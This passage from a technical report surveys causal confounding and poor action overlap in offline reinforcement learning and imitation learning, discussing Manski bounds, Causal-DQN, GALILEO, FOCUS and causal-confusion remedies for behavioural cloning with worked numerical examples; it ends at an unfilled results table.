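where m is the average outcome that the remaining patients would have had under a. Nobody observed m, but it can't be less than 0 or more than 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

p(a) · E[Y | a] ≤ E[Y | do(a)] ≤ p(a) · E[Y | a] + 1 − p(a)

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) credits the economist Charles Manski with the first bounds of this kind. These bounds require no assumption about what the doctors knew.

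In the invented hospital with severity unrecorded, half the patients received treatment and 45% of those recovered, compared with 75% of the untreated half. The recovery rate under "treat everyone" therefore lies between 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 and 0.225 + 0.5 = 0.725. Under "treat no one" it lies between 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875. The effect of treatment could be as low as 0.225 − 0.875 = −0.65 or as high as 0.725 − 0.375 = +0.35. This range includes the true value of +0.10, but it also includes zero, so we can't tell from these records whether treatment helps or harms.

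With two actions, the range for the effect is always exactly 1 wide and includes zero, whatever the numbers in the log. Before seeing any data, one could say only that the effect lies between −1 and +1. The log halves that range, but adding more patients cannot narrow it further.

A manager with no other information should leave the choice to the doctors. When they decided, 60% of the patients in the log recovered, and this figure needs no causal assumption because the doctors' own policy produced the log. It is well above the two guaranteed rates, 37.5% and 22.5%. A cautious manager who compared only those two rates might stop the treatment, which would repeat the earlier mistake with the same regret of 0.10.

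### Atari games with part of the screen hidden

Li and colleagues extend the lower bound to long sequences of decisions. They start from the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates the total future reward of each action in a given state. In their version the estimate Q(s, a) is a lower bound:

Q(s, a) = p(a | s) · [average logged reward + γ · average value of the next state] + (1 − p(a | s)) · [lowest possible reward + γ · value of the worst state]

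The value of a state is the highest Q of any action in it, and γ is the discount, as before. For a single decision whose lowest reward is 0, the formula reduces to p(a) · E[Y | a], which is 0.225 in the hospital example.

The new method, Causal-DQN, makes a small change to ordinary DQN training. After each logged step, an ordinary DQN updates its estimate for the action the demonstrator took. Causal-DQN also updates its estimates for all the other actions, as if each had earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst state. Over many steps, these updates average out to the formula, so the method doesn't need to estimate p(a | s) separately. To find the worst state, it samples states at random and takes the one with the lowest estimated value, so the result approximates the bound.

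To create confounding, Li and colleagues let a strong pretrained agent play twelve Atari games with the full screen visible, but hid part of the screen from the learner. In Pong they masked the opponent's paddle and the score. The pretrained agent tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and can't return it. Centre shots therefore usually win in the training data, and a learner that doesn't see the opponent will overestimate their value. In six of the games the mask covered only the score and the remaining lives.

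The learners watched or played for one million steps, and the researchers then tested them on the masked games:

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN, playing for itself | DQN, trained on the demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
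| Gopher | The gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| ChopperCommand | Radar map, score, lives | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131 |
| Mean of all 12 games (random play = 0, demonstrator = 1) | | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

A DQN with memory scored 0.09, no better than the ordinary DQN. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, often by playing differently. In Pong, it learned to place the ball in the corners, where the built-in opponent can't reach it. In Gopher, the demonstrator chases the gopher along its tunnel, while Causal-DQN waits near the middle and moves when the gopher breaks through.

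Confounding probably explains only part of the large gap in scores. The DQN that played for itself had no confounding in its data, since it chose its actions from the masked screen alone, yet it did about as badly as the others. Li and colleagues observed that it starts to improve after about three million steps, long after these runs ended. The DQN trained on the demonstrator's play may have done badly because of poor overlap. An expert rarely makes bad moves, so the log has little to correct a network that overrates them. Causal-DQN could reduce this error even without confounding, because it lowers the value of rare actions whatever the reason they are rare. Such explanations are hard to dismiss in Breakout, where hidden lives and scores seem unlikely to account for a difference between 1.2 and 131. Training on the same play with the full screen visible would help separate confounding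 from poor overlap, as would testing a learner that simply copies the demonstrator, but the main comparison includes neither.

The theory also assumes that the environment draws the hidden variable afresh at every step. A masked opponent in Pong moves only slightly between steps, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover the game, even though the method won it.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

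An obvious objection is that a range from −0.65 to +0.35 is too wide to guide a decision. The problem is worse for long plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the only reward (between 0 and 1) comes at the end, and the logging policy chose each planned action half the time. Each step halves the guaranteed value, so the lower bound is at most 1/1,024, even for a plan that always succeeds.

A planner only needs to rank its options correctly, so Causal-DQN can underestimate every action in Pong and still choose the right one. This works when the log comes from a competent decision-maker, because the formula gives higher lower bounds to actions taken often, and an expert mostly takes good ones. In the hospital, doctors treated exactly half the patients, so the frequency of treatment did not indicate which policy was better, and the lower bounds ranked the two policies in the wrong order.

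The bounds can also guide later experiments, where a loose bound slows learning but doesn't determine the final decision. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, do this for simulated robots. From a confounded log, they estimate an upper bound φ(s) on the best total reward obtainable from each state. A new agent then learns by trial and error, with a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) added to its reward whenever it moves from state s to s′. The bonus draws it towards states that might be good. Over a whole run, the bonuses cancel except for terms that depend on the start and the end, so they don't change the best policy. If φ is far too high for some states, the agent wastes some effort on them before learning that they are worse than φ suggested.

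This safeguard matters because the estimated φ is not a strict upper bound. For example, when actions are continuous, any exact action has zero probability, so Juliani and colleagues use a probability density instead.

They tested the method on 18 versions of standard robot tasks, hiding from the new agent one or more sensor readings that the logged agent had used. The median score relative to learning without a bonus was 1.09, compared with 0.85 and 0.98 for bonuses from two methods that ignore confounding. The bonus raised the score of a one-legged hopper that couldn't sense its thigh angle from 1,450 to 2,762, though runs differed widely. When its torso angle and all its joint angles were hidden, the hopper learned almost nothing either way (304 and 305). The bonus barely helped a running robot missing one of its angle readings (2,013 to 2,055), while an agent with memory scored 7,957,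 presumably because it could work out the missing angle from earlier readings. But the agent with memory failed on several of the harder robots.

### Narrower answers and what they assume

When no experiment is possible, the range shrinks only if someone adds an assumption. In the hospital, a doctor might be willing to assume that the treated patients were sicker on the whole, and so would have done no better than the untreated ones under either policy. Then "treat everyone" would achieve at least 0.45 and "treat no one" at most 0.75, so the effect is at least −0.30, and the naive estimate becomes the worst case. The sign of the effect is still unknown, but this one plausible assumption raises the lower limit by 0.35.

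A *proxy* is a recorded variable that carries information about the unrecorded one. Adjusting for it as if it were the confounder leaves some bias, as with the hospital chart that was right for 80% of patients. If the analyst knows how often the chart is right, and its errors don't depend on treatment or recovery, the bias can be removed completely. The chart lists 130 of the 500 treated patients as mild. If M of the 500 are actually mild, then 0.8M + 0.2(500 − M) = 130, so M = 50, which is the true number. The same calculation for the treated patients who recovered gives 45 mild cases, so the recovery rate for treated mild patients is 45/50 = 0.90, which is also correct. When the error rate is unknown, a second proxy can sometimes substitute for it, provided the two proxies carry enough information about the hidden variable.

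da Costa Cunha and colleagues tested a proxy in a dosing simulation. Each patient has a hidden sensitivity between 0 and 1, and the best dose is 1 minus that sensitivity. The simulated doctor doses by a biased guess, and the log also contains a noisy but unbiased measurement. A policy that used the measurement earned an average reward of 0.703, against 0.431 for one that ignored it. Not all of this gain comes from removing confounding. The measurement also lets the policy give different patients different doses, which would help even if the logged doses had been random. Predictions of reward improved too, with the average error falling from about 0.39 to 0.20, but their correlation with the true rewards was still only about 0.17.

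An *instrument* is something that affects the action and is related to the outcome in no other way. Suppose the hospital assigns patients at random to two doctors. The first treats half of all patients, as before, and 60% recover. The second treats every severe patient and 30% of the mild ones, which is 65% of all patients, and 61.5% recover. The second doctor's treatment rate is 15 percentage points higher and the recovery rate is 1.5 points higher, so the drug's effect is 0.015 / 0.15 = 0.10. This is the right answer, even though nobody recorded severity. It assumes that the doctors differ in nothing else that affects recovery. If the second doctor is also better at spotting complications, the estimate will wrongly include the benefit of that skill. If the drug's effect varied between patients, the answer would apply only to those whom the second doctor would treat and the first wouldn't.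 Each doctor would also need about 8,500 patients before a difference of 1.5 points was twice its standard error.

Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies with *negative controls*, such as an outcome that the action cannot affect but the hidden variable can. For example, if treated patients already had higher temperatures on arrival, the drug can't be the reason. Their method learns different parts of the causal relation from different datasets, then picks the policy with the best worst-case value. This guards against small samples and thin coverage, but not against an instrument that fails its assumption.

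*Sensitivity analysis* measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn a result. A common measure is the E-value, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden variable would need with both the action and the outcome to explain away an association. In the hospital, untreated patients recover 0.75/0.45 = 1.67 times as often as treated ones, which gives an E-value of about 2.7. Severity is strong enough to explain this difference, because mild cases are nine times as common among the untreated and, without treatment, recover about 2.7 times as often as severe ones. An analyst who thought such a confounder implausible would wrongly conclude that the drug does harm. The E-value gives only the strength a confounder would need, so someone who knows the hospital has to judge whether one exists.

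A large E-value can also reassure people about the wrong problem. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies for choosing clot-preventing drugs on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients, with a reward based mainly on disability after three months. One version appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101, with an E-value of about 18. Rhee then subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition before treatment from the reward, and the gain fell to 0.0025, too small to distinguish from zero. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, which is not enough to explain the fall.

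In a correct comparison, this subtraction would take the same amount from both policies and leave the gain unchanged. The gain shrank, which suggests that the evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity, even though severity was recorded. The prediction used 743 features and the policy's model only 421, so some of the relevant information may have been left out. An E-value concerns variables outside the data, so it does not measure incomplete adjustment for recorded ones. This E-value was also less impressive than it looked, because Rhee calculated it from the gain divided by its standard error, and a tiny gain can produce a high E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

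## A ball held near a line: recorded context with too little variation in actions

A model can misjudge an action even when its input includes everything the logging policy used, if the policy responds to each situation in almost the same way every time. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, give the example of a controller that tries to hold a ball at a height of 62.5. The ball's next height is its current height y plus the action a, plus random noise. The controller chooses an action close to (62.5 − y)/15, so it pushes hard when the ball is far below that height and hardly at all when it is near. The log contains every height and every action, and the model takes both as input.

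### Why the log also fits the opposite answer

In the true rule, one more unit of push raises the ball by one unit. But the controller follows its own rule so closely that the action gives away the height. If a is about (62.5 − y)/15, then y is about 62.5 − 15a, and substituting this into the true rule gives

next height = y + a ≈ (62.5 − 15a) + a = 62.5 − 14a

In this formula, an extra unit of push *lowers* the ball by 14. The formula fits the log because the controller pushes hard only when the ball is low, and a low ball is still fairly low one step later. The table applies both formulas to four pairs of heights and actions from an illustration by Chen and colleagues.

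| Height y | Action a | y + a | 62.5 − 14a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 13.50 | 13.50 |
| 45 | 1.17 | 46.17 | 46.12 |
| 57 | 0.4 | 57.40 | 56.90 |
| 61 | 0.13 | 61.13 | 60.68 |

The gaps in the lower rows come from small random deviations in the controller's actions. The action is a = (62.5 − y)/15 + d, where d is the deviation, so the two formulas differ by exactly 15d. If d were always zero, both would fit a log of any length equally well, as would any other formula of the form y + a − kd. In such a formula, the effect of one unit of push is 1 − k. The true formula has k = 0, a model that ignores the push has k = 1, and the formula with −14 has k = 15.

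Height influenced both the action and the outcome, but it isn't a confounder here because the model receives it as an input. The ball example is similar to the strict hospital, where doctors treated every severe patient and no mild one, except that the ball's action is continuous and slightly random. Chen and colleagues call the problem selection bias, but in this report's terms it is poor overlap. It also occurs in robot world models trained on video of expert demonstrations.

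### How much the small deviations can teach

Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression of the next height on the current height and the action. This is the right form of model, so its estimate of the action's effect is correct on average. Its precision depends on the deviations:

standard error ≈ σ / (s · √n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the ball's movement, s is the standard deviation of d, and n is the number of logged steps. The large swings in the action from 0 to 3.5 don't help, because the height predicts them and only the part of the action that the height doesn't predict counts.

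If the paper's figures for the ball are standard deviations, σ is 2 and s is 0.05, so the standard error is 40/√n. About 30 steps are enough to put −14 two standard errors away from the true effect. Showing by the same standard that the effect is positive takes 6,400 steps, or 160 if the figures are variances. Halving s quadruples the number of steps required.

A neural network trained on the same log has less to guide it than this suggests. Its training minimises the average squared error, which is 4 for the true rule and 4 + 0.0025k² for the others. The formula with −14 raises the error by 0.56, or 14%, which a long enough log would reveal. But a model that gets the sign wrong, with one unit of push lowering the ball by one unit, has k = 2 and raises the error by only 0.01, or 0.25%, so it would look excellent on held-out data.

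The training procedure can also favour a wrong answer. Engineers usually rescale inputs to have the same spread and start from small weights. For a linear model of the ball, gradient descent then first reaches about 33.3 + 0.47y − 7a, because height and action move together and the procedure splits the effect equally between them. The model can learn the rest of the correction only from deviations from that shared movement. If the heights in the log have a standard deviation of 15, this happens about 1,600 times more slowly. Stopping training early or penalising large weights can therefore leave the action's coefficient near −7. A neural network is more complicated, but its correction depends on the same weak signal.

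Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the ball's log. When they varied the action by up to one unit while holding the height fixed, the network's predictions moved in the wrong direction. Its error was small on data from the original controller and much larger on data from controllers aiming at other heights. Chen and colleagues point out in the 2023 revision that a planner looking only one step ahead would already choose the wrong action here, even without the errors that build up over long simulations, which researchers had mostly blamed for unreliable world models.

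*BECAUSE*, a later method for planning from fixed datasets, also addresses models that predict accurately but yield poor policies. It attributes this mismatch primarily to confounders in the data. That may be right for its own tasks, but the same mismatch occurs in the ball example, where no variable is hidden.

### Fitting the model where it is worst

Ordinary reweighting needs one known target policy, but a planner tries many, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A new policy also changes which situations occur, so the weights must account for situations as well as actions.

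Chen and colleagues respond by preparing for the worst case. They imagine an adversary that picks, out of all policies, the one whose data would make the current model's predictions look worst. The model then has to do well on that data:

minimise over models M the maximum over policies β of E[ w(x, a) · loss of M ]

The average is over the log. The weight w(x, a) is how often β would reach situation x and take action a, divided by how often the logging policy did.

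One can do this directly with a simulator of the ball. Chen and colleagues generated data from controllers aiming at many different heights, found the set with the largest error in each round, and trained on it. The resulting model responded correctly to the action. This is a benchmark rather than a remedy, because anyone who can collect data from every controller has no overlap problem.

For a fixed log they calculate what the adversary's data would look like. Left alone, the adversary would put all its weight on the single worst point, so they add a penalty for concentration. The ideal adversary then visits each pair of situation and action in proportion to

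(distance between the model's prediction and reality) + (randomness of the real outcome)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the randomness is the entropy of the outcome. Some situations are hard to reach, so there may be no real policy that produces exactly this pattern of visits, but the formula still shows which situations to give more weight.

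Nobody knows the distance to reality, so the practical method, GALILEO, estimates it with classifiers, as in a generative adversarial network:

1. Train a policy to imitate the logging policy.
2. Run this imitation inside the current world model to produce an artificial log.
3. Train two classifiers to tell the artificial log from the real one. One receives the situation, the action and the next situation, and the other only the situation and the action. The difference between their outputs isolates errors in the predicted next situation.
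4. Update the world model on both logs. On the artificial log, reinforcement learning rewards it for transitions that pass as real. On the real log, it fits the recorded outcomes with extra weight where its own predictions look false or where outcomes are noisy. Then return to step 2.

The adversary never exists as a separate policy. It appears only through the weights.

The derivation assumes that the logging policy gives every action some probability in every situation. Otherwise, the weights would involve division by zero. The code keeps the formulas defined by giving the imitation policy some minimum randomness and slightly blurring the classifiers' inputs. Removing this noise made the predictions worse in a test on one synthetic task. But neither step adds a real observation of an untried action. If the controller had never deviated from its rule, +1 and −14 would still fit the real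 log equally well. The method can, however, get more from a weak signal that ordinary training underuses.

### Setting the strength of the bias

The first set of synthetic tasks extends the ball example. The controller follows the same rule, except that with probability p it adds a random amount between −b and b. Smaller values of b and p make the bias stronger. The standard deviation of the controller's departures from the rule is b√(p/3), and the table sorts the nine tasks by this value. The scores are errors over the whole range of actions, averaged over three runs.

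| b | p | Standard deviation of d | Ordinary training | Reweighting | SCIGAN | GALILEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 16.1 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.12 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.052 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 12.1 | 4.7 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.029 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 18.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 14.3 | 5.5 | 13.1 | 5.0 |
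| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.013 | 33.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 37.5 | 32.0 | 25.7 | 6.2 |

The reweighting method estimates propensities and weights the log as if the actions had been uniformly random. SCIGAN is an earlier adversarial method for estimating the effects of doses. Ordinary training does well until the deviations shrink below about 0.05 and then fails badly, as expected from the regression formula. Reweighting keeps working at smaller deviations, but its average error understates how badly it does on some actions. With b = 0.05 and p = 1, its error at the worst action was 22.7, compared with 4.1 for GALILEO.

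GALILEO's result in the last row is surprisingly good. By the regression formula, an analyst would need about 380,000 steps to establish the sign of the effect there (190,000 if the noise figure is a variance). Either the log was very large, or something other than the evidence in the log biases the method toward the right kind of curve. In the second case, the method might be biased toward the wrong kind of curve on other problems. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

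The table also shows a much simpler fix. When the controller changed one action in twenty by up to one unit, ordinary training did nearly as well as any other method. Chen and colleagues object that nobody can inject noise across the whole range of actions in real applications, which is true of drug doses, for instance. But a little noise may be enough. If the ball's controller added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the random variance in each step would rise from 4 to 4.25, and the regression would need 64 steps instead of 6,400.

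The second set of tasks has no sequence of decisions. It combines real patient features from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a database of tumours, with simulated responses to different doses. The simulated doctor draws each dose from a bell-like distribution that peaks at the best dose for that patient, and a higher α clusters the doses more tightly around the peak. For one type of response, raising α from 2 to 20 to 50 increased the error of ordinary training from 0.38 to 1.50 to 3.06, and GALILEO's from 0.34 to 0.67 to 2.04. GALILEO had the lowest average error in eight of the nine tasks. Reweighting was erratic, with an error of 6.57 even at α = 2, perhaps because its estimated propensities had the wrong shape. Surprisingly, although GALILEO is designed around the worst case, its error at the worst dose was higher than at least one rival's in at least four of the nine tasks.

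### Simulated robots

The three continuous-control tasks use standard simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a running "half-cheetah". Chen and colleagues trained each model on data from one mediocre policy, then tested it on data from an expert policy and on a mixture of data recorded while the mediocre policy was still learning.

| Body | Method | Training data | Expert data | Mixed data |
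|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Ordinary | 0.404 | 3.311 | 2.246 |
| | GALILEO | 0.378 | 2.287 | 1.411 |
| Walker | Ordinary | 0.467 | 1.825 | 1.239 |
| | GALILEO | 0.490 | 1.514 | 0.968 |
| Hopper | Ordinary | 0.034 | 0.464 | 0.574 |
| | GALILEO | 0.037 | 0.322 | 0.408 |

GALILEO reduced the error on other policies' data by 17% to 37%, but its error on expert data was still three to nine times its error on the training data. The ordinary models' errors on the unfamiliar data grew as training continued. An expert also reaches positions that a mediocre policy never does, so these errors come partly from too little variation in the actions and partly from situations missing from the training data.

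The models were less useful for planning. None produced a reasonable policy over the usual 1,000 steps, so the team cut the runs to 10, 20 and 40 steps. GALILEO's policies then averaged 51, SCIGAN's 42 and those from models trained the ordinary way 21, where 100 is the score of a policy trained in the real simulator. All the half-cheetah policies stood still or ran backwards.

### Delivery allowances at Meituan

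Some of the team worked at Meituan, a Chinese company that delivers restaurant meals. Its couriers choose which orders to take, and at busy hours there are too few couriers. The company therefore adds an allowance to the fee for each order, and varies the allowance by hour within a fixed daily budget. Human experts had long set these allowances, raising them when couriers were scarce and lowering them when there were plenty.

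In the log, high allowances coincided with low supply. An ordinary model fitted the log well but predicted, in nearly all of the six cities, that paying couriers more would make them take fewer orders. A planner that relied on it would have cancelled the allowances. GALILEO predicted in every city that higher allowances would increase the number of orders taken, which matches common sense but doesn't prove that the predicted size of the effect is right.

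The company also ran a randomised trial of allowances in one city. Chen and colleagues ranked the trial's cases by each model's predicted effect and checked whether the top-ranked cases responded more. GALILEO's ranking beat a random order, but the ordinary model's did not.

Finally, they used the GALILEO model to plan allowances and tested them. They split each city at random into two parts, recorded ten days under the old policy, and then ran the new policy in one part for 14 days. The outcome was the share of orders that a courier accepted within five minutes. It rose by 1.63, 0.79, 0.41, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.14 percentage points relative to the change in the other part. If the new policy made no difference, all six figures would be rises by chance one time in 64. The figures have no error bars, and couriers who moved between the two parts of a city could have inflated them. The trial also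 compared the new policy only with the human experts, so we can't tell whether a simpler fix, such as a model fitted to the randomised data, would have done worse.

It is harder to tell which fault misled the ordinary model. Its inputs included the weather, current orders and each courier's history, and Chen and colleagues treat the situation as fully recorded. But experts who set allowances by hand may have known about a football match or a road closure that the log left out. That would be confounding, which GALILEO isn't designed to remove. The correct direction of GALILEO's curves suggests that too little variation in the allowances was a large part of the problem, but it does not rule out confounding as well.

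### Leaving out inputs that have no effect

Another approach is to work out which inputs affect each outcome and use only those to predict it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car whose speed depends on its pedals but not on its windscreen wipers. A model trained only on rainy days may learn that switching on the wipers slows the car. The journal version, *Offline model-based reinforcement learning with causal structured world models*, traces such errors to the logging policy's bias toward certain actions.

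Their theory covers linear models. Suppose the outcome is β times a true cause C, and a spurious input S is nearly equal to g times C in the log. Then

(β − λg) · C + λ · S

fits the log almost equally well for any λ. A common way to choose among such fits is to penalise large weights, and under the penalty they analyse, λ lies between −½ and ½. With β = g = 1 and a nearly perfect correlation, it is about ⅓, so the wipers receive a third of the credit that belongs to the pedals. The expected prediction error on unbiased data is then at most

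X · |λ| · (|g| + 1) + c

where X is the largest value an input can take and c is the error that even the true model makes. Each further spurious input adds another such term.

A second bound, for planning, limits the error in a policy's estimated value to the sum of two terms. The first grows with the difference between the new policy and the logging policy, and the second grows with the share of spurious inputs. Removing every spurious input eliminates that part of the second term but doesn't change the first. The first term is 2√2 · R · √ε / (1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward, γ the discount and ε the divergence between the two policies. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and R, no two values can differ by more than 100R, yet this term exceeds 100R once ε passes about 0.00001. The bound therefore supports the general idea but is of little use for judging any actual planner, and a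 higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher error. The theory also assumes that the causal structure is known.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues have to learn the causal structure. Their method, FOCUS, tests whether each current variable is statistically independent of each next-step variable when the other current variables are held fixed. Holding these fixed removes associations due to common causes. The test does not hold other next-step variables fixed, because conditioning on a shared effect can create an association between unrelated causes. For each next-step variable, FOCUS removes the inputs that the test finds to be independent of it. It then passes the model to MOPO, an existing planner that avoids actions whose predicted results are uncertain.

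In a toy driving task, FOCUS identified 99.3% of the causal links correctly, compared with 65% when the test held everything else fixed. The returns were as follows, with MOPO alone as the comparison:

| Task | Data | FOCUS | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy car | Random actions | 68.1 | −30.3 |
| | One mediocre policy | −58.9 | −50.1 |
| | Mixed policies | 86.2 | 46.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | Random actions | 23.5 | 8.5 |
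| | One mediocre policy | 24.9 | 2.5 |
| | Mixed policies | 49.2 | 43.4 |

The pendulum is the only standard robot task in the comparison. In other standard robot tasks, the simulator computes many small movements between recorded steps. By the next recorded step, almost every variable has affected almost every other, so FOCUS has nothing to delete.

It also failed on the toy car's least varied data, a failure Zhu and colleagues attribute to extreme bias. An independence test needs variation too, but it can use only the variation that remains in each variable once the other inputs are held fixed, and a consistent driver leaves very little.

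Knowing the correct structure would not have settled the ball example either. Height and action both affect the next height, so a correct diagram includes both inputs and is consistent with both +1 and −14. A learned diagram could be worse. In a log of 400 steps, a linear version of the test would put the effect of height about 7.5 standard errors from zero, but the effect of the action only half a standard error from zero. The test would most likely remove the action from the diagram, leaving a model in which pushing the ball does nothing.

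## Imitating a driver: the brake light and Traffic-World

Engineers can also use a log like the ball controller's to copy whoever produced it. In *behavioural cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a network receives what an expert saw and learns to output what the expert did. It can still confuse cause and effect, even though it never predicts the result of an action.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard blacked out. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. In the recordings this works, because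 a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. When A itself drives, the light comes on only after A brakes, and A brakes only if the light is on.

### What makes the driver brake

The hospital's model was wrong about p(y | do(a)), the outcome if someone sets the action, whereas Network A is wrong about p(a | do(x)), the action the driver would take if someone set part of the scene. The driver would brake if a pedestrian stepped into the road, but not if a mechanic switched the brake light on by hand. De Haan and colleagues prove that a policy that matches the expert under all such interventions must rely on exactly the variables the expert relied on, assuming no influences happen to cancel out.

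Both errors come from logs in which action and context are correlated. The hospital's model attributed the effects of severity to the drug, and network A attributes the driver's decision to the light. de Haan and colleagues call the previous moment a confounder because it influences both the light and the driver's next action. But the pedestrian is also in A's image, so A has every variable it needs. The recordings have too few moments when the light is on with no pedestrian ahead, or off with one, which is a form of poor overlap. If the driver reacted to a hazard that the camera didn't show, a variable would be missing as well, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the example that way.

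### Why the loss stayed low

In an invented recording of 10,000 frames with 50 stops averaging 40 frames each, the brake light shows what the pedal did one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, which makes 100 errors and an accuracy of 99%. A network that uses the view of the road but misreads 2% of the frames scores 98%. Training therefore favours the light, and the rule will also score higher on any held-out recording of the same driver. But a car that follows the rule and starts with the brake released will never brake, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed.

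An extra input can make a model drive worse, even though it can only improve the best possible fit to the recordings. De Haan and colleagues reprint an example from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the video game GTA V and gave only one of them the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
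| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

de Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the problem occurs in realistic driving. It has the right symptoms, though nobody checked what the first network relied on, and a network with more inputs also has more ways to meet unfamiliar ones.

Their own tests are better controlled. They used MountainCar (in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley), the one-legged hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Each task had two versions, only one of which included the expert's previous action in the observation. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. The demonstrations and network architectures were the same for both versions. All the networks reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those that received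 the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform the task as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they scored lower even though their validation loss was also lower.

A statistical test on the recordings doesn't find the true causes either. In MountainCar, the two true causes share 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the previous action shares 0.65. With the previous moment held fixed, all three values fall below 0.03 bits, because the car's position and speed follow almost entirely from the previous moment. An independence test of the kind FOCUS uses would therefore find no cause for the expert's action.

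### Trying out sets of causes

The repair proposed by de Haan and colleagues starts by splitting the observation into n separate factors. Each factor either influences the expert or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ candidate sets of causes. With 30 factors there are over a billion, far too many to train a network for each. They train a single network instead:

action = f(x ⊙ G, G)

Here x is the list of factors and G is a list of zeros and ones, one for each factor. Multiplying them erases every factor whose entry in G is 0, and the network also receives G, which indicates the erased factors. Training draws a new G at random for each example. After training, each G gives a policy, and a G with a 0 for the brake light gives a policy that ignores the light.

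The method can't make this choice from the recordings, because a policy that uses the light may fit them best, so it runs trials instead. In each trial, it picks a G, runs the corresponding policy for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression of reward on G then gives each factor a weight, and later trials favour the factors that seem to help. Every trial provides some evidence about every factor, so the method doesn't have to test each set. This shortcut assumes that the factors contribute to the reward more or less independently.

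If an expert is available, the method can instead run a mixture of the policies, select the situations in which they disagree most, and query the expert about what to do there. The expert's answer for a single frame with a pedestrian ahead and the brake light off would distinguish between the two explanations of braking.

In MountainCar and the hopper task, trials identified the correct causes and closed most of the gap within tens of episodes. On the hopper, an imitation method that learns by comparing its own behaviour with the expert's needed about 1,500 episodes. Expert queries also found the correct causes in both tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger. In DAgger, a standard method, the expert labels the situations the learner gets into, and the learner continues training with those examples added. It needed hundreds of labels for MountainCar and tens of thousands for the hopper.

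For the Atari games, another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which itself reduced performance somewhat. Trials then raised the scores in Pong and UpNDown to match those of a network whose screens didn't show the previous action, and also improved the score in Enduro. Expert queries didn't help in any of the three games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect guide to scoring points.

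The method needs inputs in which causes and distractions are separate factors. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the result after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. The method also needs trials, and trying the wrong policy in a real car can cause a crash. In these tests, the researchers had added the misleading input themselves.

### Copying the last action

The planted input in all five tasks was the previous action, which a network can often infer even when it isn't given as an input. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes on every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the expert on every frame but one, but it never starts moving. They call this the *copycat* problem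 and expect it when an expert's actions change slowly and recent observations reveal the past ones.

To check whether policies were copying their own past actions, the researchers trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the hopper, the prediction error was about eight times smaller. Some clones controlling the half-cheetah robot never started moving.

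Dropping the earlier observations would prevent copying, but these robots sensed only the positions of their joints, and one reading doesn't show how fast a joint is moving. The designer has to choose between a missing variable and an input that invites copying. Wen and colleagues keep both readings and filter them. One part of the network encodes the observations, and an adversary tries to recover the previous action from the code. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so the encoder has to remove only what the code reveals about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals. A second penalty limits the total amount of information in the code. Average rewards were as follows:

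| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
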